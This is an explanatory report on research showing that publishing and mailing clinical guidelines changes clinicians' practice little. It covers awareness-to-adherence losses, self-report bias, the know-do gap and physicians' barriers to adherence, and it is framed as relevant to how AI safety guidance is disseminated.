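# Why publishing clinical guidelines rarely changes what clinicians do, and what this implies for AI safety guidance

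## What is a clinical guideline, and what counts as passive dissemination?

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to care for patients with a given condition. A panel of clinicians and researchers reviews the evidence, weighs the benefits and harms of the options, and writes down what it thinks clinicians should do. The panel hopes that doctors and nurses will then treat patients differently. Medical researchers have studied for decades whether they do, and usually find that publication alone changes practice a little or not at all. This finding matters to other fields that publish advice for professionals in the same hope, including AI safety, where researchers summarize for the companies that build AI systems what they know about making those systems safe.

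The standard modern definition of a guideline comes from the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report, *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. It defines guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", and requires them to be informed by a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review is a search for all the relevant studies according to a plan fixed in advance. The Institute's 1990 definition didn't mention one. By 2011 people were using "guideline" for expert advice and consensus statements of very uneven quality, and the Institute wanted to separate the rigorous guidelines from the rest.

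Nobody controls who may issue a clinical guideline. In the United States, medical specialty societies, patient advocacy groups, insurers, commercial companies and a federally supported task force have produced thousands, some of which conflict. *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, a 2026 review, covered 227 guidelines. Professional societies produced 124 of them, and most of the 227 reached readers through journals and websites.

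Many guideline recommendations rely on expert judgement because strong evidence is lacking. Fewer than 15% of the recommendations in the main European and American heart guidelines of 2013 to 2024 rest on solid evidence from randomized trials or meta-analyses, according to *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*. So a doctor can depart from a guideline without ignoring trial evidence.

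For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that writes guidelines for the English health service, recommends nine routine checks for people with diabetes. Holman, who analysed the records of about 1.6 million patients in England and Wales, lists the checks and notes that guidelines call for each one at least once a year. Three are blood tests for HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), cholesterol, and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). A fourth tests urine for albumin, a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys. The other five are blood pressure, body mass index, smoking status, a foot examination, and a retinal examination. None of these checks requires unusual skill, but it is difficult to do all of them every year for every patient.

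### Diffusion, dissemination and implementation

*Translating guidelines into practice* (Davis and Taylor-Vaisey, 1997) describes how guidelines are usually developed and distributed in Canada. A sponsoring body picks a clinical problem, gathers the evidence, drafts recommendations and endorses them. It then mails the guideline to its members or publishes it in a journal. After that, various groups "may attempt" to get clinicians to use it. The main distinction in this field is whether anyone takes this last, optional step.

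The vocabulary for it goes back to Jonathan Lomas, a health researcher at McMaster University in Canada. In *Retailing Research* (1993), he argued that medicine had passed through one way of moving research into practice, had settled on a second, and was only starting to consider a third.

Lomas called the old way passive diffusion, in which researchers publish and a practitioner may or may not come across the paper. This works only if practitioners look for research, can judge it, and base their decisions on it, and Lomas thought the evidence had undermined all three assumptions. He cited a finding that only 30% of practitioners looked at the methods of the studies they read. *Diffusion-Dissemination-Implementation Continuum*, a page from the US National Cancer Institute, attributes to him a definition of diffusion in which "a small body of highly motivated recipients" absorbs the information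 first.

In dissemination, unlike in the older model, a credible organization selects studies, condenses them into a short summary, and sends it to the people who should act on it. Guidelines are the typical product. Lomas granted that this spares clinicians a great deal of sorting, but he pointed out that it still assumes, as the older model did, that people who acquire information will change what they do.

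Implementation starts from the clinician's surroundings. Hospital managers can set up reminder systems or peer review, insurers and governments can change fees, patients can ask for the recommended care, and respected colleagues can argue for it. Lomas wanted all of these channels used at once to put the research summary into practice. In a companion paper, *Diffusion, dissemination, and implementation* (1993), he assigned diffusion to journals, dissemination to academics and medical organizations together, and implementation to local people with money and authority.

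For the diabetes checks, diffusion means that a journal prints a study on foot examinations and a few keen doctors read it. Dissemination means that NICE condenses that study and many others into a list of nine checks and emails the list to every practice. Implementation means that a practice sets its software to flag each patient whose foot check is overdue.

In this report, "passive dissemination" means publishing, mailing or emailing a guideline without taking any further step to get it used. It covers Lomas's first two stages, diffusion and dissemination, but not his third. Lomas called diffusion "passive" and dissemination "active"; later writers combined "passive" with "dissemination". Active implementation is any added step, such as a reminder, a visit, a payment or a changed default. Davis and Taylor-Vaisey made the same distinction, calling mailing or publishing the guideline the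 "primary" strategy and anything that reinforced it "secondary". Researchers who run trials usually call the mailed material "printed educational materials".

In practice, the line between passive dissemination and implementation is blurry. Suppose a health ministry mails the diabetes guideline to every practice with a pad of tear-off slips reminding patients to book an eye examination. A reviewer might reasonably file the trial under printed materials, because the ministry only posted an envelope. But a pad kept on the desk reminds the doctor at each consultation, and a slip taken home may prompt the patient to come back and ask for the examination, and both are implementation methods. If adherence rose, it would be hard to say whether the guideline or the pad had caused it. A sensible rule is to treat a mailing as a mixed case if anything in it is meant to influence what happens during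 a consultation.

Software has made passive dissemination harder to identify, since the same text can sit on a website, arrive in a newsletter, or appear inside a decision aid. Kumbargere Nagraj, Lubelwana Hafver and colleagues (2025) complain in *Dissemination strategies of clinical practice guidelines* that writers use "dissemination" and "implementation" interchangeably and that most earlier reviews combine the two. Anyone who quotes an average effect for "dissemination" therefore needs to check what the clinicians in those trials received.

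### How researchers measure a change in practice

The basic measure is adherence, the share of eligible cases in which the clinician does what the guideline recommends. Measuring it requires identifying the eligible cases first. For the eye check, *Association of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act With Ambulatory Quality* identifies the people with diabetes and then counts how many of them had a retinal examination.

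Researchers prefer to measure compliance from medical records because clinicians report their own habits inaccurately. Davis and Taylor-Vaisey describe a survey of Ontario family physicians in which 78% of respondents said they followed guidelines on lowering blood fats, but further questioning showed that 5% did.

Records also have limits, because adherence can be measured only for the parts of a guideline that somebody can check. In *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024) began with 5,609 recommendations from 139 guidelines. They discarded 2,136 at the outset, some for vague wording ("may", "could") and some because staff were unlikely to record the relevant facts. After merging duplicates and having a panel of experts review the rest, they had 236 usable indicators.

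To find out whether a mailing worked, researchers compare adherence between practices that received it and practices that did not. If adherence is 60% with the mailing and 56% without it, the absolute difference is 4 percentage points, so four more patients in every hundred got the recommended care.

Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of adherence are the share of patients who received the care divided by the share who did not, so adherence of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and adherence of 50% gives odds of 1. The odds ratio between those two groups is 1.5, which a reader could mistake for a 50% improvement, although the absolute difference is 10 percentage points. An odds ratio of 1.5 also describes a rise from 5% to 7.3%, or from 90% to 93.1%, so readers need to know the starting adherence to work out how many more patients received the care.

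Sometimes no comparison group exists, for instance when a national body releases a guideline to everybody on the same day. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series. They measure adherence at regular intervals before and after publication, and ask whether the later points depart from the earlier trend. A simple version of the model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

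Here $Y_t$ is adherence in month $t$, $T$ is the month of publication, and $D_t$ is 0 before publication and 1 from then on. The starting level is $\beta_0$, the existing trend is $\beta_1$, the jump at publication is $\beta_2$, the change in slope afterwards is $\beta_3$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Suppose adherence had been rising by half a percentage point a month, stood at 50% at publication, and reached 55% six months later. The existing trend alone would have brought it to 53%, which leaves only 2 of the 5 points that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the guideline. Even those 2 points could have another cause from around the same time, such as a drop in the price of a drug.

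A randomized trial deals with that problem, but a doctor who has read a guideline cannot forget it when treating patients in the control group. Researchers therefore randomly assign whole practices or hospitals to each group, a design called a cluster randomized trial.

This has a statistical cost. Patients in one practice share the same doctors and the same routines, so their care tends to be alike, and the fiftieth patient from a practice adds much less information than the first. The design effect expresses the loss:

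$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of patients per practice and $\rho$, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike patients in the same practice are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than patients from different practices, and 1 if everyone in a practice gets identical care.

A trial with 40 practices, 20 in each group, and 50 patients from each practice has 2,000 patients. With $\rho$ at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 patients provide as much information as about 580 independent ones. If adherence is near 50%, a trial of 2,000 independent patients would estimate the absolute difference with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.4 percentage points. Clustering widens this to about ±8.1 points. A mailing that raised adherence by 4 points would probably show no statistically significant effect in this trial.

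Recruiting more patients from the same practices barely helps. With 500 per practice, or 20,000 in all, the trial would still provide only as much information as about 770 independent patients. Spreading the original 2,000 over 400 practices, five from each, would provide as much as almost 1,700. Hibbert and colleagues faced a similar choice when the pandemic forced them to cut the target for their care home survey from 400 residents to 300. They kept all 25 homes and took fewer residents from each.

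### How large the gap is

The *Diabetes profile* (2026), an official statistical release, gives the latest national figures for diabetes checks in England. In the year to March 2025, 58.2% of people with type 2 and other forms of diabetes received eight of the nine checks, as did 43.0% of people with type 1. The release omits the ninth, retinal screening, because the data were not available. These percentages are not comparable with earlier years because the audit behind them now gives practices 12 months to finish the checks, down from 15.

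They are also all-or-none, so a patient who misses one check counts the same as one who misses eight. If every type 2 patient with incomplete care had missed just one check, the average check would have reached almost 95% of patients. The true average must be lower, because some people miss several. Blood pressure and HbA1c checks have the highest completion rates, while urine tests and foot checks lag.

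All-or-none scoring can make care look poor when the list of recommended services is long. ODPHP, the US government's disease prevention office, reports that in 2022, 7.2% of adults aged 35 and over received every high-priority preventive service recommended for them, compared with 8.5% in 2015. The office detects little or no change between the two years.

Adherence tends to be a little above half when each recommendation is counted separately. In the South Australian care homes that Hibbert and colleagues studied in 2021, it was 53.2%, ranging from 12.2% for depression to 81.3% for bladder and bowel care. *The quality of health care delivered to adults in the United States* (2003) gave the best-known older estimate, that adults in 12 metropolitan areas received 54.9% of recommended care across 439 indicators. The two studies covered different patients and recommendations, so their similar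 results do not show that care has stayed the same for two decades.

The size of the gap also depends on which guideline one uses. *US Public Health Gains from Improved Treatment of Hypercholesterolemia* uses a national sample from 2013 to 2020, in which 23% of the adults without existing heart disease were taking a cholesterol-lowering drug. The 2018 American guideline would make 47% of them eligible, and the 2019 European guideline 87%.

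Some of the shortfall is probably good medicine. *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology* cites an estimate that less than 60% of care across the Australian health system follows guidelines, and notes that departures can be justifiable. A patient may decline a treatment, or have a second illness that the panel didn't consider. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of passive dissemination alone, since English practices miss diabetes checks even though a national audit counts them every year and publishes the results by area.

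## Where between publication and practice is a recommendation lost?

In June 1986 a Canadian panel released a consensus statement advising doctors to perform fewer cesarean sections. A research group that included Jonathan Lomas had organized the panel, and the group later checked what Ontario obstetricians knew about the statement, whether they agreed with it, and how often they still performed cesareans. Nobody had done much to promote the statement beyond publishing and mailing it, so the study was an early test of passive dissemination.

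*Profile of a Consensus Development Program in Canada* describes how Lomas's group produced statements like this one. Researchers looked through administrative data for treatments that doctors seemed to use against the evidence. Staff reviewed the literature, giving the most weight to the best-designed studies, and panelists, most of them clinicians, rated whether the treatment was appropriate in typical cases. The process took 6 to 15 months and cost 70,000 to 100,000 Canadian dollars. The group then published this statement in journals and mailed it to some of the specialists it concerned, and several professional organizations endorsed it.

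The statement gave guidance on women who had already had a cesarean and women whose baby was in the breech position (bottom or feet first). The alternative to surgery was a trial of labour, in which the woman tries to give birth vaginally and doctors operate only if it goes badly.

Lomas and his colleagues surveyed hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement's release. They also obtained hospital discharge data, which show what operations doctors actually performed. Between 87% and 94% of the obstetricians had heard of the statement, and between 82.5% and 85% agreed with it. They knew its content less well, answering 67% of the questions about the recommendations correctly. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement* (Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, 1991), from the same research program, reports that the wrong answers tended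 to be more conservative than the panel's advice. Some obstetricians who said they agreed with the statement may therefore have had a milder version in mind.

A third of the hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of the statement. The cesarean rate that obstetricians reported for women with a previous cesarean fell from 72.2% to 61.1%. But the discharge data showed cesarean rates 1.15 to 1.49 times as high as those obstetricians reported, and only a slight change from the earlier upward trend. Lomas called the effect on actual practice "minimal, although statistically significant".

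The recommendation was lost mostly after obstetricians agreed with it, not for lack of publicity. Their attitudes already matched the statement's advice before its release, and when given hypothetical cases, they were willing to consider a trial of labour. Pierre and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals lacked the facilities for one or had unduly restrictive formal policies. The reasons obstetricians didn't act on the advice may have included fear of lawsuits and patients' preferences.

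In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, printed the objection that one study could not support a general conclusion about guidelines. The objection is fair, because the study covered one operation in one province and had no comparison group of obstetricians whom the statement had not reached. By 1993, however, Lomas could cite other evaluations, few if any of which had found a significant increase in research-based practice.

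### Four steps from hearing about a guideline to following it

The Ontario team had measured awareness, agreement and behaviour without a formal account of how one leads to the next. Donald Pathman, a family medicine researcher at the University of North Carolina, and his colleagues proposed one in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (Pathman, Konrad et al., 1996). In their model, a physician who ends up following a guideline passes through four steps: awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence.

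*Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998) defines the steps using the example of a new childhood vaccine. A physician is aware once she learns of the recommendation, perhaps from a journal, a colleague or the television news. She agrees when she understands the reasons for it and approves of them. She adopts it when she endorses it to patients and prepares to change her practice, for example by ordering the vaccine and training her staff. She adheres if her patients consistently receive the vaccine as recommended.

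If every physician had to complete each step before starting the next, the share who adhered would be a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of all physicians who become aware of the recommendation, $p_2$ the share of aware physicians who agree with it, $p_3$ the share of those who agree who adopt it, and $p_4$ the share of adopters who adhere to it. Small losses at each step compound. Freed and colleagues point out that if 95% of physicians get through each step, only about 80% adhere, which may be too few to vaccinate enough children to stop a disease from spreading. If 76% get through each step, only a third adhere.

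Pathman's team tested the model on two vaccine recommendations. The first, made by a federal advisory committee in 1991, was that all American infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. The second was to use a newer, acellular vaccine for children's fourth and fifth doses against pertussis, or whooping cough. In late 1993 the team mailed questionnaires to 3,014 family physicians and pediatricians in nine states, and about two-thirds replied. The table converts the team's percentages into numbers per 1,000 responding physicians.

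| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Acellular pertussis vaccine for later doses |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 984 | 898 |
| Agreed | 704 | 665 |
| Adopted | 777 | 463 |
| Adhered | 301 | 352 |

The last row counts physicians who said that they regularly followed the recommendation, not eligible patients who received the care.

For hepatitis B, only 16 physicians in 1,000 had not heard of the recommendation. Telling them would have produced about five more adherent physicians, if they had then behaved like the rest. By far the largest loss came at the last step, where only 301 of the 777 physicians who had adopted the recommendation adhered to it. The pertussis recommendation ended up with a similar number of adherent physicians but lost physicians earlier, mostly at agreement and adoption. About three-quarters of those who adopted it also adhered, compared with 39% for hepatitis B.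 If the hepatitis B adopters had adhered at the same rate as the pertussis adopters, about 590 physicians in 1,000 would have adhered.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hepatitis B series added three injections to the infant schedule. Freed and colleagues report that many parents, nurses and even physicians initially balked at several injections in one visit, and that booking a separate appointment delayed the vaccine. The acellular pertussis vaccine replaced an injection that children were already getting, so a practice that had decided to stock it had little else to change.

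The table also shows that the steps are not a strict sequence, because more physicians had adopted the hepatitis B recommendation than agreed with it. This would make $p_3$ in the formula 777/704, or 1.10, but a share cannot exceed 1. Pathman and colleagues found that the answers of 87.9% of physicians fitted the model at every step, and that the only significant departure came from the 11% who had adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it.

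If all the percentages describe the same respondents, that last figure gives a rough estimate of how many physicians both agreed with the recommendation and adopted it. About 110 of the 777 adopters did not agree, so about 667 did. That is about 95% of the 704 physicians who agreed, leaving about 37 who agreed but did not adopt it. More than a third of the physicians who did not agree also adopted it.

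Outside pressure seems to have led some physicians to adopt the hepatitis B recommendation without first changing their minds about it. *Pediatrician and Family Physician Agreement with and Adoption of Universal Hepatitis B* (Freed, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) reports evidence of this from the same nine-state survey. Pediatricians with more than half of their patients in managed care plans, which set rules for the doctors they pay, were more likely to have adopted the recommendation but no more likely to agree with it. The plans had probably made the decision for some of them. Physicians who said that parents asked for the vaccine also had higher odds of adoption than those who did not, 11.3 times as high for family physicians and 6.7 times as high for pediatricians. Both estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 4.3 to 29.8) and depend on the doctors'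 own impressions of what parents wanted.

The two specialties also differed widely, which averages for all physicians don't show. In the same analysis, 83% of pediatricians agreed with the hepatitis B recommendation and 90% had adopted it, while 57% of family physicians agreed and 64% had adopted it. Few family physicians were unaware of the recommendation, but many doubted that vaccinating every infant was in their patients' interest.

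Some physicians who have not adopted a recommendation when they are surveyed may adopt it later. Freed, Bordley and colleagues (1994), in *Universal hepatitis B immunization of infants*, had asked similar questions in North Carolina soon after the recommendation came out. After three months, 82% of pediatricians and 48% of family physicians had heard of it, and 37% and 23% agreed with it. Eight months later, when both specialties' academies had endorsed the vaccine, agreement had risen to 66% and 32%, and 53% of pediatricians and 23% of family physicians had adopted it. Adoption in the nine-state survey, less than a year after that, was far higher in both specialties. The surveys covered different places, so they can't be used to calculate an exact growth rate, but anyone who had judged the recommendation on the North Carolina results would have been too pessimistic about adoption.

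### The weak step depends on the kind of recommendation

Vaccination is an unusually simple case because it is a discrete act that nearly every child needs and that staff routinely record. For *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011) searched all medical topics and found 11 studies, covering 29 recommendations, that had measured awareness, agreement and at least one of adoption and adherence. Some physicians dropped out at each of the four steps, and median adherence was 34%, close to the figures for both vaccines.

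The step with the greatest loss varied with the type of recommendation. For recommendations about drugs, awareness was high and the largest drop came between adoption and adherence, so doctors who had decided to prescribe a drug often did not prescribe it when they should have. For recommendations about medical management, the largest drop came between awareness and agreement, where doctors had heard the advice but did not accept it.

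Mickan and colleagues concluded that efforts to improve adherence should be tailored to each step. If a drug recommendation fails at the last step, sending doctors a second copy or a better argument is unlikely to help much, because they are already convinced. A prompt during the consultation has a better chance. If doctors dispute a management recommendation, a prompt would mostly remind them of advice they reject, and the guideline's sponsors would do better to answer their objections.

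The 34% figure is rough. It comes from a few studies, some of which contributed several recommendations, and researchers have no agreed way to measure adherence. *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* cites an earlier review of 43 reports in which adherence ranged from 1% to 100%, and whose author thought the results could not be compared. The pattern of high awareness and much lower adherence is more dependable than the median, because it appears in very different places. In *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, a study from Khartoum, 92% of doctors knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but adherence was 38%. A survey of Indonesian primary care physicians, *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, applied Pathman's four steps to diabetes care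 and also found that high awareness did not always lead to adoption or adherence.

### Why doctors report more adherence than researchers find

The Khartoum doctors and the Ontario obstetricians both overstated how closely they followed the guidelines. This casts doubt on Pathman's figures, because his team used questionnaires to measure every step, including adherence. If the physicians who answered overstated their adherence as much as the Ontario obstetricians did, true adherence to the hepatitis B recommendation was below 30%.

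Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, estimated how much clinicians usually exaggerate their adherence. They found 326 studies of guideline adherence from 1980 to 1996, but only 10, including the Ontario one, had comparable measures of what clinicians reported and what researchers found in medical records, discharge data, prescriptions or direct observation. These 10 studies yielded 37 comparisons. Clinicians reported higher adherence than the objective measure showed in 87% of them, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points.

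Adams and colleagues note that this error is larger than the improvement that many attempts to implement guidelines achieve. A researcher who relies on questionnaires could easily mistake a change in how doctors describe their work for a change in what they do. Yet relying on self-reports was becoming more common, and by 1995, 41% of adherence studies used them alone.

The reviewers discuss several explanations. Clinicians may give the answer their profession approves of, or the one they think the interviewer wants, particularly if the interviewer is a respected colleague. They can also misremember dates, since people tend to recall events as more recent than they were. A doctor who examined a patient's feet 15 months ago may sincerely report doing so within the past year.

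Two of the comparisons that found no overstatement came from a study of how general practitioners in Pakistan treated diarrhoea. The researchers thought these doctors didn't know the guidelines, and a doctor who doesn't know a recommendation can't adjust his answers to match it. Adams and colleagues suspected that disseminating a guideline puts clinicians under social pressure to say they follow it, though they had no direct proof. If they are right, mailing doctors a guideline can raise reported adherence by teaching them the correct answer, without changing how they treat patients. The Ontario results fit this explanation well, because reported cesareans fell by 11 points after the statement while actual cesareans hardly changed.

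However, some of the apparent exaggeration may be care that nobody wrote down. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, reviewed studies that had observed clinicians directly, using recordings, an observer in the room or a trained actor posing as a patient. They judged the evidence on the accuracy of self-reports inconclusive, and found that medical records were often incomplete, especially for advice. In a study that taped consultations with 16 general practitioners in Nottinghamshire, the doctors' notes included 83% of the blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the advice on smoking.

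Suppose a doctor advises 60% of her patients who smoke to quit and accurately reports this to a researcher. If her notes capture 31% of those conversations, the researcher will find advice recorded for about 19% of the smokers and wrongly conclude that she overstated her adherence by 41 percentage points. So a gap between self-reports and records is weak evidence of exaggeration when the recommendation is about talking to patients. It is much stronger evidence when the recommendation is about prescriptions or operations, because staff are unlikely to leave something like a cesarean out of a discharge record.

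The exaggeration can also be modest. *Clinician Awareness of Adherence to Hypertension Guidelines* surveyed 139 primary care clinicians at three American medical centers for veterans and checked their answers against the centers' databases. The clinicians believed that 75% of their patients were taking the drugs that guidelines recommended, and the true share was 67%. They overestimated results by much more, as they thought 68% of patients had their blood pressure under control when 43% did. The clinicians who performed worst overestimated their performance the most.

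Passive dissemination seems to have worked for a Scandinavian guideline on head injuries in children. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* reports that 76% of survey respondents said they used it regularly, and contrasts this with the much lower adherence in the review by Mickan and colleagues. The paper suggests that this may be because the guideline had no validated rival in Scandinavia, and because it appeared in the most common national medical journal and on the website that Swedish doctors use most. Regular use and adherence are not directly comparable, since a doctor who uses a guideline regularly may still depart from it in many cases. But even after subtracting the 27 points by which clinicians typically overstate their adherence, about half of the respondents would be regular users, so the guideline probably did better than most.

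Sending in actors avoids both the doctors' optimism and the gaps in their notes. Researchers train healthy people to describe a fixed set of symptoms and pose as ordinary patients at clinics. The researchers later test the same doctors' knowledge by openly giving them the same case. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research in low- and middle-income countries*, an overview of this method, reports that in most studies doctors did worse with the actors than in the test, a difference that researchers call the "know-do gap".

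*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* compared how village and township doctors handled test cases with how they treated actors who complained of the same symptoms, which should make a doctor suspect tuberculosis. A doctor handled a case correctly by ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or by referring the patient elsewhere. The doctors got 81% of the test cases right, 45 percentage points more than when they saw the actors. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found a similar difference among community health workers in Ethiopia. 84% of them knew that they should check whether a sick child had diarrhoea, but 41% did so when researchers observed them. Clinicians may do slightly better on a test because they know that somebody is marking their answers. But ignorance cannot explain most of the missed tuberculosis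 cases in China, because the same doctors usually knew what to do when a researcher asked them.

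## What reasons do physicians have for not following guidelines?

Researchers usually sort physicians' reasons for not following guidelines using a scheme from *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999), a review of three decades of research. The reviewers screened 5,658 titles and kept 76 articles. These contained five studies based on interviews or focus groups and 120 surveys, which asked physicians a total of 293 questions about possible barriers. The reviewers defined a barrier as anything that limits adherence and that somebody could change, which excluded a physician's age or specialty.

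"Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?" (Cabana et al., 1999) identifies seven types of barriers. Physicians may not know that a guideline exists, or may not be familiar with its contents. Their attitudes can also be a barrier, because they may disagree with the guideline, doubt that they can carry it out, doubt that it will improve outcomes, or keep practicing as they did before. The seventh type is external barriers, which stop even a physician who knows the guideline and wants to follow it.

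### The seven barriers

A physician lacks awareness if she doesn't know that the guideline exists. In the surveys, the share of unaware physicians ranged from 1% for guidelines on asthma and on measles vaccination to 84% for those of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention. A physician lacks familiarity if she has heard of the guideline but can't say what it recommends. Only three surveys measured both, including the Ontario study of cesareans, and in all three lack of familiarity was more common. Cabana and colleagues probably overstate lack of familiarity, though, because when a survey tested several points of a guideline, they used the point that the most physicians got wrong.

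Physicians who disagree with a guideline may interpret the evidence differently, think the benefit is too small to justify the cost or discomfort, or doubt that it applies to their own patients. As many as 91% of physicians disagreed with an American Academy of Pediatrics recommendation on the antiviral drug ribavirin. Other physicians object to guidelines in general because they see them as "cookbook" medicine or a threat to their autonomy. These general objections are more common than objections to a specific guideline. At least 10% of physicians disagreed on 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, but on only 29 of 47 questions about specific ones. A poll about guidelines in general will therefore tend to overstate how many physicians would reject a particular guideline.

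Physicians may not follow a guideline because they doubt they can do what it recommends, a barrier called low self-efficacy. For example, a doctor may accept that her patients should eat better but doubt that she can teach them how. In one survey, 65% of physicians reported this barrier for nutrition education. About two-thirds of the surveys that reported low self-efficacy were about counselling or health education.

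Outcome expectancy is the belief that the recommended action will work. Cabana and colleagues cite an estimate that a doctor's advice raises the share of smokers who quit from 3% to 5%. A doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 of them carry on smoking, and she can't tell which two of the other five quit because of her. Two extra quitters per hundred prevent a great deal of illness across a country, but no single doctor can notice the effect, and she could easily conclude from her own experience that the advice is useless.

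One reason is inertia, which means habit or a lack of motivation to change it. In a survey about infant sleeping position, 66% of respondents reported inertia. The review also notes that a guideline may be harder to follow if it tells doctors to stop doing something than if it tells them to do something new.

External barriers include patients who refuse the recommended care, guidelines that are confusing or contradict each other, and shortages of time, staff or money. For example, a hospital with no anesthesiologist on call at night may be unable to reduce planned cesareans safely, because a trial of labour can end in an emergency cesarean.

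| Barrier | Surveys that asked about it | Physicians reporting it, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | 46 | 1% to 84% | 54.5% |
| Lack of familiarity | 31 | 0% to 89% | 56.5% |
| Lack of agreement with a specific guideline | 33 | 1% to 91% | not given |
| Low self-efficacy | 19 | 1% to 65% | 13% |
| Low outcome expectancy | 8 | 8% to 90% | 26% |
| Inertia of previous practice | 14 | 23% to 66% | 42% |
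| External barriers | 34 | not given | not given |

The median for awareness may be a misprint, since the paper gives the same figure, 54.5%, as the median response rate of those surveys.

The second column shows what researchers asked about, so it doesn't rank what stops physicians. Researchers asked about awareness almost six times as often as outcome expectancy, perhaps because awareness is easy to put in a questionnaire. Of the 120 surveys, 70 (58%) examined only one type of barrier and none examined more than five. Researchers who ask only whether physicians have heard of a guideline can't learn whether those physicians have time to follow it. Comparing the medians doesn't give a reliable ranking either, because each median comes from a different set of guidelines and physicians.

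The surveys also relied on closed questions, so physicians could choose only from the reasons researchers had thought of. Cabana and colleagues list several reasons that nobody had asked about, including discomfort with uncertainty, the influence of drug company representatives and the fear of standing out among colleagues. They wanted researchers to use the seven types like a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of conditions that could explain a symptom, and to check which are present before choosing a remedy.

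### Why doctors order X-rays that guidelines advise against

Guidelines discourage routine X-rays for low back pain, but general practitioners still order many of them. Baker, Lecouturier and Bond (2006), in *Explaining variation in GP referral rates for x-rays for back pain*, interviewed 29 general practitioners in North East England, some who ordered many of these X-rays and some who ordered few. Both groups knew the guidelines and felt pressure from patients and institutions to order X-rays. But the heavy users believed that X-rays reassured patients and that this could outweigh the risks. They were also more pessimistic about what else they could offer, and thought that refusing an X-ray would damage their relationship with the patient.

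Cabana's scheme has no obvious place for these beliefs. A doctor can accept that an X-ray won't help the patient's back and still order one because they expect the consultation to go better if they do. *Factors affecting general practitioners' decisions about plain radiography for back pain*, another interview study, revised the scheme to cover such cases. It added "process expectancy", a belief about how following the guideline will affect the process of care, and "feelings expectancy", a belief about the difficult feelings that following it may provoke.

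The revision also changed what counts as a lack of knowledge. Under the new wording, physicians diverge from a guideline when they don't know its criteria and don't already use them. A doctor who has never heard of the guideline but rarely X-rays backs already follows it without knowing it, so telling her about it wouldn't change what she does. The revised list of external barriers includes access to services that is too easy as well as too difficult, which makes sense for a guideline meant to reduce the use of a test.

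Almost two decades after Baker's interviews, *Australian General Practitioners' Use of Diagnostic Lumbar Spine Imaging* reached much the same conclusion. The Australian doctors broadly understood the limits of early imaging for acute back pain, but they still ordered it because of the risks they perceived and pressure from other people and the health system.

### What doctors blame now

Recent reviews put more weight on doctors' working conditions. *Barriers and facilitators of adherence to clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Shehu, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies published since 2011 and extracted 138 barriers. The largest group, 39, concerned the working environment and its resources, such as lack of time, poor reimbursement and employers who don't support guidelines. Another 24 were faults in the guidelines, such as being too long or too theoretical, 23 were beliefs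 about consequences, and only 10 concerned knowledge.

These counts need the same caution as Cabana's, because a complaint that comes in many varieties will produce a long list even if few doctors make it. The gap is much smaller if we count studies instead of barriers. Of the 24 studies, 17 reported barriers or helpful factors related to the environment, and 14 reported some related to knowledge. All of the quantitative studies also had a high risk of bias because some physicians didn't reply.

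Physicians often say they don't follow guidelines because of their patients. In *In guidelines physicians trust?*, a survey of 46 German physicians about diabetes guidelines, 93% said patients' inability to follow the treatment was often a reason for non-adherence, and 78% said the same of patients' lack of motivation. A review of earlier reviews, *Individual, health system, and contextual barriers and facilitators*, also found that patients' expectations often conflict with the doctor's opinion.

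*Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline* allows a partial check on this explanation. It surveyed general practitioners about how closely they followed each main recommendation on eczema and which barriers applied to it. On average, 65.6% agreed that patients' behaviour was a barrier, and only 6.6% said they disagreed with the recommendation. But reported adherence was only weakly related to patient factors. It correlated much more strongly with knowledge (0.55) and with attitudes such as disagreement (0.40 to 0.62), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

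Doctors may cite patients as a barrier because it is more comfortable than admitting that they don't know or don't accept the advice. Difficult patients may also reduce every doctor's adherence by a similar amount. They would then matter a great deal without explaining why some doctors adhere more than others. The survey can't separate these explanations. Because the same doctors reported both the barriers and their own adherence, some of the correlation may also come from doctors trying to give consistent answers.

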